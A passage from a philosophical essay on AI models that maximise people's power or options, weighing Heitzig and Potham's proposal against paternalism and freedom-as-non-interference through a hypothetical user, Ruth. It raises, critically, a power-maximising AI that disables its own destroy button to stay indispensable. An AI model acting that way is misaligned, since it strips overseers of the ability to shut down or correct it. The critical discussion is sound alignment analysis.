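People also lose options in ways less extreme than death. Myers and colleagues point out that a family with a new child has far fewer places to go on holiday, yet nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children. Ruth gave up savings and four years of evenings for the rural hospital, and other people take religious vows. Using one option usually means giving up others, so a person who kept every option open would do very little.

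Heitzig and Potham's partial answer is that a goal Ruth is never allowed to carry out is not within her power. Their AI therefore has a reason to let her take the school job, even though she then can't work at the hospital. This answer works well for choices that leave her plenty of options afterwards, but badly for those that close off the most options, which include many of the decisions people most want to make for themselves.

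### Whether this is the same worry with a different quantity

elbow921 complained that no human has any say in what will happen under a maximiser. That would not quite be true of an AI that maximised people's power. An AI that maximises welfare steers towards the particular future in which welfare is highest. But people have the most power when many futures are within their reach, so an AI that maximised Ruth's power would arrange a great deal while leaving her own choices to settle which of those futures comes about.

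However, nobody has asked Ruth whether she wants this power. She might prefer a quiet life with few decisions, or, if she were in constant pain, she might care much more about relief than about options. The AI would treat her pain only to the extent that it stopped her from doing things. That would often mean treating much of it, but the AI would have no reason to improve how she felt for its own sake. If it kept widening her choices against her wishes, for her own good, that would be paternalism, even though its aim was to increase her agency. A hedonist would add that the AI was wrong about what is good for her.

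The AI would also keep the final say. Ruth's individual power depends on what the assistant is likely to do, so an assistant that could overrule her but never would does not reduce it. This is close to Carter and Kramer's view that freedom depends on the probability of interference, and Pettit would object to it for the same reasons. Heitzig and Potham offer an optional change that partly addresses his objection. The AI could assume that at every step it has a small chance of breaking down, or of turning against people and minimising their power. It would then have a reason to ensure that people could manage without it and that it could not do them too much harm.

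That change would also fix a flaw in Myers and colleagues' comparison of a good assistant to a good parent, who helps a child make decisions that matter without prescribing the best life for the child. Good parents also prepare their children to do without them. An AI that disables its own destroy button because people have more power with it than without it instead makes itself harder to remove, and its reason to do so grows stronger as it becomes more helpful.

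Heitzig and Potham also mention a way to use their measure without maximising it. An AI could help its users in the ordinary way, but only through actions it did not expect to reduce people's total power in the long run. Ruth could then have her quiet life, because the assistant would have no reason to press more options on her. Power would work as a limit, much like one of Nozick's side constraints. Heitzig and Potham warn that at times no available action might satisfy this limit. The limit also applies to people's total power, so the assistant could still take some power from Ruth if people with less gained enough. Nozick's constraints protect each person separately, so a limit of that kind would have to apply to Ruth's own power, whatever others stood to gain.
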